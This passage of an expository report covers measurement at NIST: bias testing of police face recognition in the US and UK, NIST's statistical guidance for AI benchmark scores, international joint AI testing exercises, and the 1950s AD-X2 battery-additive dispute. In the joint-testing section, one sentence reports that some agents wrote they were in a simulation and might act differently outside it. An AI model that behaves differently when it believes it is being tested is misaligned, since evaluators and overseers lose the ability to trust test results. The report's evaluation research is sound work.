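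Both sides had real results to cite. The industry had the small differences in false non-matches and the best one-to-many algorithms, and its critics had the large differences in false matches for most of the algorithms. But both sides generalised about a technology whose products varied enormously. Grother and colleagues refused to average over algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. The widely quoted factor of 100 came from one-to-one comparisons of people born in different countries, so it didn't apply to a police search of American mugshots.

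NIST did not say whether anyone should use face recognition, or how large a difference in error rates would be acceptable. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any use of biometrics. They also left out photographs from surveillance cameras and the internet, and human review of the candidates. Some police searches have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 closest faces. The researchers considered differences in the algorithm's false positive rate immaterial in such searches, because every search for someone who is not in the database returns false candidates. The result then depends on the human reviewer, and the researchers cited evidence that people are often bad at comparing unfamiliar faces.

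In 2023 NIST divided the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers tasks such as estimating age. In 2025 NIST was still accepting new algorithms on a rolling basis and publishing their error rates by group.

American debate has turned to cases in which police or shops acted on a bad match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most of the known victims were not white. It also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a mistaken match, which smaller differences in error rates between groups would not have prevented.

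### Britain's 2023 study

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then had NPL, Britain's metrology institute, test the NEC software they both used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. For live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, the results depended on the threshold, the similarity score required for a match. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. About one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert with 10,000 faces on the list, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at that threshold. At lower thresholds,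 Black people set off significantly more false alerts than white or Asian people.

Police and their critics both found support in this study too. According to Perala (2023), the chief constable of South Wales said the study "confirms" that his force's use of the technology did not discriminate, and the force used the study to justify resuming that use. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could reduce through their choice of settings. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) welcomed the independent testing and the improved accuracy but wanted more oversight.

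The chief constable's claim went further than the evidence. False alerts were so rare at 0.6 that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. The claim also holds only while a force keeps to the setting. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has adopted NPL's recommended threshold of 0.64, but police can lower it without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

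### The search of the national police database

British police also search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database roughly 25,000 times a month, using software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a Home Office-commissioned test of this software.

NPL used photographs of 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the person. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these, so there was almost no room for differences between groups. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was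 a false positive. The table gives the results in per cent. "Found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person, and the other columns give the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one false candidate.

| Threshold | Found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
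| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. This ratio is imprecise, because the white women's 0.1% probably represents a single false positive. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 women. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. However, the difference between ethnic groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

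As the threshold falls, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates shrinks, but the difference grows. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was only about five times the rate for white women, but it was 57 percentage points higher. Someone could make the software look fairer by quoting the ratio at 0.70, or less fair by quoting it at 0.80, even though 0.70 is much worse for Black women.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives in the test, but a different inequality then appeared. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. When the software misses someone, investigators lose a lead, which helps that person if they are guilty.

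A false positive harms someone in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person the police are looking for, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. The harm to each group therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) recalculated its results at 0.70 as if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women's share of the false top candidates dropped from 37% to 9%, and NPL remarked that the mix of people in the searches can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. But Black women accounted for only 1% of the arrests it used, so they were still heavily over-represented. This may be partly because the test database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers from each group.

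The test was easier than real police work. The photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which makes false matches more likely unless the software corrects for size.

### What the police and the Home Office did

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs knew about the bias by September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Its documents show that the share of searches returning a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

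How many of the lost matches were correct is unclear. In NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct identifications by only about 8 percentage points. Either most of the lost matches were false, or poor photographs from real cases score so much lower that the new threshold also excluded many correct ones. The police could have checked this on a sample of past searches in which they later confirmed the suspect's identity. The council's documents, as reported, contain only the total, so readers can't tell from them whether the tool was useful or produced many wrong suspects.

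The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that the algorithm was more likely to return false candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported a success rate of over 99% at the setting police used. In NPL's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the threshold, so outsiders could not look up the error rates that applied.

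The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before its statement of 5 December. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing because the ICO met regularly with the Home Office and the police.

By then the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, one of the companies with undetectable differences between groups in NIST's 2019 test. NPL tested it on the same set of photographs, and the Home Office announced that the algorithm had no statistically significant bias. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a small test is less likely to find a real difference significant. Cognitec's software would also pass on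 false positives at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough volunteers to rule out anything larger.

The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate how forces used the searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and some officers searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces. These findings undermine the Home Office's main defence, which was that trained staff would catch the software's errors.

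One of those errors had already led Thames Valley Police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of south Asian heritage, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the national software had confused him with another man. A single case can't show how often such errors lead to arrests, and neither can NPL's test, because it excluded the human reviewers.

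### Why the numbers survived the dispute

The police never disputed NPL's measurements, and the Security Industry Association criticized the conclusions others drew from NIST's data, not the data itself. Earlier tests had been easier to dismiss. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the threshold at 80%, well below what the company recommended for police work. Nobody could make that objection to NIST's tests, because developers had chosen what to submit and NIST published how the errors changed with the threshold. NPL also gave results for five thresholds and followed the international standards for testing biometric systems.

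NIST also had photographs that no university or campaign group could have collected, and no company had seen them. NPL's set of 401 volunteers was much smaller, and NPL has kept using it, most recently to test live recognition software from the company Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the set makes systems easier to compare, but if the volunteers are unusual in some way, every test will have the same flaw.

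The two institutes differed most in who controlled publication. NIST runs a standing programme with permission to publish from the start. NPL was working for a customer, and the police had changed the threshold and changed it back before the regulator or the public knew about the issue. A contract requiring publication within, for example, three months would have been a small burden and might have made it harder for the police to reverse the change. Publicity can have an effect. Essex Police paused live facial recognition after academics found that its cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

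Measurement cannot settle how many false suspects are acceptable for each correct identification, or how much the rate of false suspicion may differ between groups. The British government now plans a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Those standards cannot decide anything unless they specify the largest acceptable difference between groups at the threshold the police use, a figure that Grother and colleagues found missing in 2019.

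## NIST's guidance on the statistics of benchmark scores

In its face recognition tests, NIST defined each error rate before measuring it. People who evaluate language models often publish a single percentage without specifying what quantity it estimates or how uncertain it is. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI, NIST's unit for testing frontier models, write that evaluators commonly leave the quantity unspecified and that many published comparisons of models ignore uncertainty. A company that buys the top model in such a comparison may be choosing one that ranked first by chance.

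In February 2026 CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a proposed remedy, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report separates two quantities that usually go by the same name. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have contained. Similarly, a pupil's mark on a spelling test of 100 words shows how many of those words the pupil can spell, but the teacher usually wants to know how well the pupil can spell all the words at that level.

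The best estimate is about the same for the fixed benchmark and for the wider population of questions, but the uncertainty differs. The benchmark estimate is uncertain because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. The estimate for the wider population has this uncertainty too, but it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

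### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each and gets 70% of the 500 answers right. It nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on others, and its chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.35 across questions.

The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and it has two parts:

between questions: 0.35² = 0.1225

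within questions: 0.21 − 0.1225 = 0.0875

The first part reflects differences between questions, and the second reflects the model's inconsistency on the same question. A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | √(0.0875 / 500) | ±2.6 points |
| Accuracy on the wider population | √(0.1225 / 100 + 0.0875 / 500) | ±7.3 points |
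| Neither: all 500 answers wrongly treated as independent | √(0.21 / 500) | ±4.0 points |

The ±4.0 margin is too wide for the fixed benchmark and much too narrow for the wider population. It would be right for 500 different questions asked once each. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore spend the budget on new questions, if there are any, rather than on repeats. Even unlimited repeats of the same 100 questions would only reduce the margin from ±7.3 to ±6.9. Reaching ±3 with five runs per question would take about 600 questions.

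A comparison of two models has to account for the fact that both answered the same questions. Suppose a second model has the same spread, and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across questions. The margin on the difference between their scores is then ±5.7 points for the wider population. An evaluator who treated the two results as unrelated would get ±10.4 points and might miss a real difference.

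The wider population of questions is an idealisation, because people write and then select benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random from a complete list. The ±7.3 therefore applies to questions that the same writers would have produced in the same way, and does not indicate how well the model would do in chemistry or law generally.

### Separating difficulty from ability

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, if p is the chance that a certain AI model answers a certain question correctly,

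log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. For the same questions, an AI model with an ability of 2 has chances of 88% and 50%. The GLMM treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, typically a bell curve. A computer finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best fit all the answers at once. Averaging p over the distribution gives an AI model's generalised accuracy. Item response theory, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the same idea.

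The researchers tried this on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals were needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. They were valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed them and the GLMM narrowed them further, while the estimates stayed similar. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, which means that one did better on this test but might not on another set of similar questions.

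The GLMM also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models, so either different things are hard for models and people or the labels are poor.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate the two kinds of variance. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which consists of judging whether arguments are valid. These models tended to get the same penguin questions right or wrong every time, but were less consistent on any given fallacy question. A developer could look for what the failed penguin questions have in common. For the fallacies, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer might help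 more.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple form above assumes each question is equally difficult for all models, which is doubtful if one model is strong in chemistry and another in physics. NIST notes that a GLMM offers some ways to check its assumptions. An evaluator with a single model and a large benchmark gains less from a GLMM, and the formulas in the table are easier to explain to a buyer.

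### The draft on running benchmarks

AI 800-3 covers the analysis of scores, while the broader AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarking from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, its advice is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI.

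NIST asks evaluators to start by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then document whether the benchmark measures that property directly or only something related to it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, keeping claims within the benchmark's scope, and taking care with internet access, because a model can use it to look up the answers. The statistical part builds on NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty, so NIST is applying its existing work in metrology to AI.

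CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders know only those that the commenters posted themselves. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, praises the draft's structure but objects that it concentrates on how often a model is right and neglects how reliable it is. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their case is strong for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A company can plan around an agent's failures only if it fails at the same tasks each time, and a single run can't show whether it does.

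The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups had a different objection. The alliance had followed the draft while testing whether language models steer home buyers towards particular neighbourhoods by race. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the most important decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure, and the draft gives no explicit advice on discrimination at that stage. The groups asked NIST to require tests for discrimination in areas such as housing and lending. NIST can't require anything in a voluntary document, but it could add discrimination to its examples of what to measure.

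The alliance used a second AI model to score the answers, and warned that a company could withdraw such a "judge" model, which would break the procedure. When staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

### TEVV-Athlon and the NIST AI Consortium

A benchmark score may provide little information about how a system will work in a particular hospital or bank. To address this problem, NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own aims. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The organisation ends up with a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital might, for example, combine a benchmark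 with a supervised trial on one ward.

Comments closed on 6 October 2026. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomed the draft as a useful change for managers who rely on checklists. But if two hospitals use this flexibility to design their own assessments, nobody can compare the results, and comparability is a large part of what people want from a metrology institute.

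The same tension had come up over a related NIST project, a "zero draft" of a standard on testing AI, which NIST prepares with outside help and then hands to the private standards bodies. NIST planned to keep the draft general and leave out specific methods because they were changing so fast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, asked for separate detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Both positions are reasonable, since detailed rules would soon be out of date, but people couldn't use a standard without them to judge whether a particular test was good enough. Once the international committee takes up the text, NIST will have no more influence over it than a typical contributor.

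One of the six task groups in the NIST AI Consortium works on the zero draft. NIST set up the consortium as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations, and renamed it in May 2026. The other five groups work on evaluation methods, templates for documenting AI systems, annotating data for ARIA, weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, and chemical and biological security. NIST admits technically capable organisations in the order they apply, and each signs a research agreement. The consortium therefore gives NIST access to expertise that it could not easily hire. But the consortium's new aims include promoting the use of American AI, which makes NIST harder to accept as a neutral judge of American and foreign models.

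### Joint tests between laboratories

The formulas above cover random variation in the answers and in the choice of questions. They leave out the effect of the laboratory, which can be seen only when laboratories compare results. An international network of government AI institutes, founded in November 2024, has published three joint tests.

In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives these results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

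| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, Singapore and the United States used the same worked examples in the prompt, but their first results differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to limits on answer length and to how each scoring program extracted the final number. After they corrected for these, their results nearly agreed.

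On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the American score was 9.4 points above the British one. Metrologists judge such a gap by dividing it by the combined 95% margins of the two results. A ratio above 1 means that the stated uncertainties can't explain the gap. The network doesn't define its plus-or-minus figures, but they closely match the standard errors expected from the number of questions. If they are standard errors, the 95% margins are about 0.8 and 0.6 points, which combine to √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0, so the ratio is 9.4. The ratio for the British and American results on GSM8K is about 1.

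Both laboratories probably did the arithmetic correctly, but they used the same name for different quantities. One measured what the model does with plain instructions, and the other measured what it can do after experts have tuned the prompt. A regulator worried about misuse needs the second figure, while a company with untrained staff may need the first.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, moved on to agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how changes in the set-up affected the hacking results on Intercode, a collection of practice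 challenges:

- **Prompts.** Two elaborate prompts, meant to help the agents reason, reduced one model's success rate from 67.5% to about 62%. For another model, the worse of the two reduced it from 56.5% to 50.8%.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced the first model's score by 39%. The second model was less sensitive, perhaps because other settings limited its range of words.
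- **Attempts.** The second model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The worked example shows a similar pattern. Its margin for the wider population falls from ±9.0 points with one run per question to ±7.3 with five and ±7.1 with ten. But the settings didn't affect every test equally. South Korea's institute changed the temperature in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect.

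The exercises resemble a metrology intercomparison in that the laboratories all test the same object. An open model suits this well because every laboratory can have an identical copy, whereas a metal weight can pick up dirt or wear down.

In other respects they fall short of the kilogram comparison, which required every institute to state an uncertainty. In the pilot, Singapore stated none, and the teams corrected their results together. The network did publish Singapore's original figure, so readers can see how large the fault was. In a stricter comparison, the institutes would agree on a procedure, submit sealed results and include the effect of prompts and settings in their stated uncertainty.

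Not all the institutes did their own measuring. In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran the main tests while the others translated tasks and judged the transcripts, although France and South Korea also ran variations. Only three members ran the hacking evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This was useful training, but it was more like one laboratory's experiment with many examiners than a comparison between laboratories. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint test since then.

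### Precise scores for the wrong property

In the fraud and leakage tests, each agent received 156 tasks per language, and its pass rate was meant to show how safely it behaved. Across languages, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. At a pass rate near 46%, the random choice of 156 tasks alone gives a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, so Seah and colleagues were right not to read much into small differences between languages.

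More tasks would reduce that margin, but the pass rate would still mix safety with competence. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't operate its tools. Cases that nobody could assess because of a technical fault stayed in the total, which lowered the rate. An incompetent agent that did no harm could therefore look unsafe. In English, execution failed in about 30% of harmless tasks.

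The scoring had a similar weakness. Two AI models judged the transcripts alongside the human annotators and disagreed with them in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient, so an evaluator who relied on them alone would get a biased result, and repeating the test would not remove the bias. Some agents also wrote that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently outside it.

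A GLMM can hide such faults as well as reveal them. In the hacking test, a scan of the transcripts flagged internet access problems in almost all of about 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. Some of the flagged tasks may have been impossible without a connection. The GLMM would give them a high difficulty, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out why, though the difficulty estimates are useful for choosing which ones to read.

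*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) starts from the claim an evaluator wants to make. The evaluator first decides whether the claim concerns something directly checkable, such as performance on a defined task, or an abstract property such as reasoning, and then looks for evidence that fits. NIST's draft on benchmarks starts in much the same way. But people who know about fraud should judge whether a test of fraud measures safety, and a metrology institute has no special authority on that question.

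### Who has adopted the guidance

The clearest adopter of NIST's guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), as the network has been called since late 2025. In February 2026 its members agreed that uncertainty estimates are "critical for statistical validity", according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators, followed in July and explicitly builds on AI 800-2. This adoption partly reflects NIST's own influence, since NIST's CAISI founded the network and helped shape the consensus.

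To get the best out of a model without overstating its score, the network sensibly advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. But it suggests starting with only 20% to 30% of the questions reserved for the final score. In the worked example, that might leave 25 questions, and the margin for the wider population would grow from ±7.3 to ±14.7 points. The network notes that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage, a caveat that evaluators with small benchmarks should take seriously.

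Researchers have begun to cite AI 800-3, for example in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an August 2026 audit of evidence about AI progress. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) credits it with improving the statistics of benchmarks, but argues that even a rigorous accuracy figure can't justify deploying an agent, because it doesn't show whether anyone could catch the agent's errors. Other recent studies also use GLMMs. For example, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) accounts for the difficulty of each of 428 items. These studies are weak evidence of NIST's influence, because psychologists used GLMMs long before 2026.

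Large AI developers have shown little public sign of adopting AI 800-3. They have a reason to hesitate, since accurate intervals for the wider population of questions would make many new models' leads over their rivals look uncertain. Buyers would benefit from seeing that uncertainty. A government department could ask every bidder for the number of questions, the number of runs and both margins of error, which developers could supply with almost no effort.

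## Two disputes that tested NIST's independence: a battery additive and a random-number standard

NIST's statistical guidance is voluntary and names no products, so AI developers can ignore it. In the early 1950s, however, findings by the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, were ruining a battery-additive manufacturer's sales, and his campaign against them led the government to dismiss the bureau's director. Half a century later, NIST adopted a random-number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications. The generator probably gave the NSA a secret way to predict the numbers. The bureau knew more about batteries than its opponents did, but NIST knew much less than the NSA about this kind of cryptography.

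### How the bureau tested AD-X2

A lead-acid battery left discharged for a long time builds up large, hard crystals of lead sulphate on its plates and then barely takes a charge. Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from Oakland, California, sold packets of salts called AD-X2 that he said would revive such batteries. A packet cost $3, and advertisements promised batteries would last two or three times as long, according to *Politically Charged* (2025), an article in the history of science magazine *Distillations*. Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook, vouched for the product as Ritchie's paid consultant.

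The bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of its own history. Since 1931 it had answered enquiries with a circular that condemned all additives without naming brands. Ritchie wanted an exemption for his additive, AD-X2. The bureau's chemists found that it was almost entirely magnesium sulphate (Epsom salts), sodium sulphate (Glauber's salts) and water. Many of the additives that had already failed were mixtures of the same two salts.

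A six-volt car battery has three cells. The bureau typically put AD-X2 into one or two of them, left the rest untreated, and compared the cells as it charged and discharged the battery. The untreated cells were essential because Ritchie's instructions also told customers to clean the battery posts, top up the liquid and charge slowly. Those steps alone revive many weak batteries, so a satisfied customer could not tell whether the maintenance or the salts had helped.

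The bureau's first published evidence on AD-X2 was thin. Its January 1951 circular drew on five badly sulphated batteries, only one of which had received AD-X2; the other four had received a rival product or mixtures made in the laboratory. The case against AD-X2 rested more on chemistry, since the same salts form the same solution whatever the brand, and on an Army trial that found no benefit in 200 batteries in service. Between March 1952 and May 1953 the bureau ran larger tests of AD-X2, on 126 batteries with 378 cells, in some cases following a procedure that Randall had designed.

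These tests were much shorter than the life of a battery, so the bureau had to infer the long-term effect from measurements such as capacity. The tests also could not exclude a very small benefit. But Ritchie claimed that AD-X2 revived dead batteries, and a short test can check that claim.

### Ritchie's objections and the rival tests

Ritchie's distributors wrote to their senators, and 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the bureau in the second half of 1951. In one reply, the bureau described how the complaints had changed. At first the distributors said the bureau had refused to test AD-X2. Then they said it had tested only in the laboratory, where results meant little. Finally they accepted that laboratory tests mattered but said the bureau's were faulty.

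The bureau had given them some grounds for complaint. George Vinal, who ran its battery section, tested AD-X2 privately in January 1949, but that June he answered a request for a test as though he had not done one. In 1950 the bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body that campaigned against misleading advertising, announce that AD-X2 did not work, which broke the bureau's rule against publicly judging named brands. The bureau also failed to use the samples that the Federal Trade Commission had supplied, so the commission could not link the result to those samples in a legal case and had to ask for another test. None of this made the measurements wrong, but it helped Ritchie present himself as the victim of an unfair process.

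Allen Astin, who became acting director in 1951, tried to settle the matter by personally supervising a test in May 1952. The test followed a procedure that Ritchie had said was sure to show the product's merits, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). The bureau again found no benefit, and Ritchie said it had departed from the agreed procedure.

Ritchie's supporters cited two other sets of tests. The first came from military installations, where two of the six main sites reported good results with AD-X2. According to NIST, the military itself criticised one of the favourable tests because nobody had checked whether a slow charge would have worked equally well without the additive. The second set was by Harold Weber, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used acid much weaker than a real battery's. Weber found that treated batteries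 stayed cooler while charging, but warned that such differences probably did not matter in practice. According to Distillations, Ritchie and his allies in Congress nevertheless used Weber's results to declare the bureau "psychologically incapable of giving AD-X2 a fair trial".

Schooley writes in *Allen V. Astin*, an account for the association of former NIST staff, that the MIT testers reported that AD-X2 revived certain batteries, but that an MIT spokesman later denied this before Congress. Under either version, Weber's findings were weak evidence for a product that people would use in ordinary batteries.

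### The dismissal and the protest

In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail, citing fraud. Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, had chaired a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the order. On 24 March his department asked Astin to resign, and Astin agreed at once. Weeks said the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", and that choosing its head was his responsibility.

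When the news broke a week later, the American Physical Society, the Federation of American Scientists and many other scientific organisations protested. The historian Martin (2025) describes physicists as reluctant to enter politics so soon after the government had rebuffed their advice on nuclear weapons. Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff, more than a tenth of its workforce, threatened to leave at a time when the bureau was doing a great deal of military work.

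Congress had also created a visiting committee to oversee the bureau, and it reported directly to the commerce secretary. Some members had doubted that Astin was the right director and considered using the affair to replace him. They came to defend him as the political stakes became clear, and the committee demanded his reinstatement. On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences examined the bureau and its tests of AD-X2. Schooley attributes this retreat to the committee's demand, but Distillations reports that Eisenhower ordered it.

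Senators questioned Astin for two days in June. The chairman, Edward Thye, could not believe that so many experienced businessmen would keep buying something useless, and he wanted evidence from the field. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical because batteries in the field differ in age, use and maintenance, and these differences can hide an additive's effect unless the test is very large. His reasoning was sound, but it required senators to trust the laboratory, and they were holding the hearing because they doubted it.

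Astin also declined to explain why customers were satisfied. The bureau's scientists had several plausible explanations, but he said the question called for market research, which was not the bureau's job. Thye came to respect him personally but still did not accept the finding. Physics Today's *The AD‐X2 Case* (1953) reported that the committee concluded it was still an open question whether AD-X2 worked, and asked the Post Office to drop the fraud order.

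Weeks announced on 21 August that Astin would remain as director. The Academy published its reports in October, upholding both the tests and the bureau's conduct, according to Martin. This order of events suggests that the published reports did not decide whether Astin stayed, though Weeks may have known by August what they would say. The scientists had saved Astin's job, but the Post Office dropped the fraud order because it could not prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. AD-X2's sales collapsed over the next few years, and a judge dismissed Ritchie's claim for $2.4 million in damages.

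Astin kept his post because the visiting committee had direct access to the secretary, the government needed the bureau's staff, and scientists outside government organised quickly. No legal protection of the post stopped Weeks. Astin's temperament also helped. Edward Condon, his outspoken predecessor, had resigned after years of attacks from congressmen who suspected him of communist sympathies, and would have been harder to defend. The bureau still lost some 2,000 people to new military laboratories, and NIST counts the dispute among the reasons.

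### Two constants and a hidden relation

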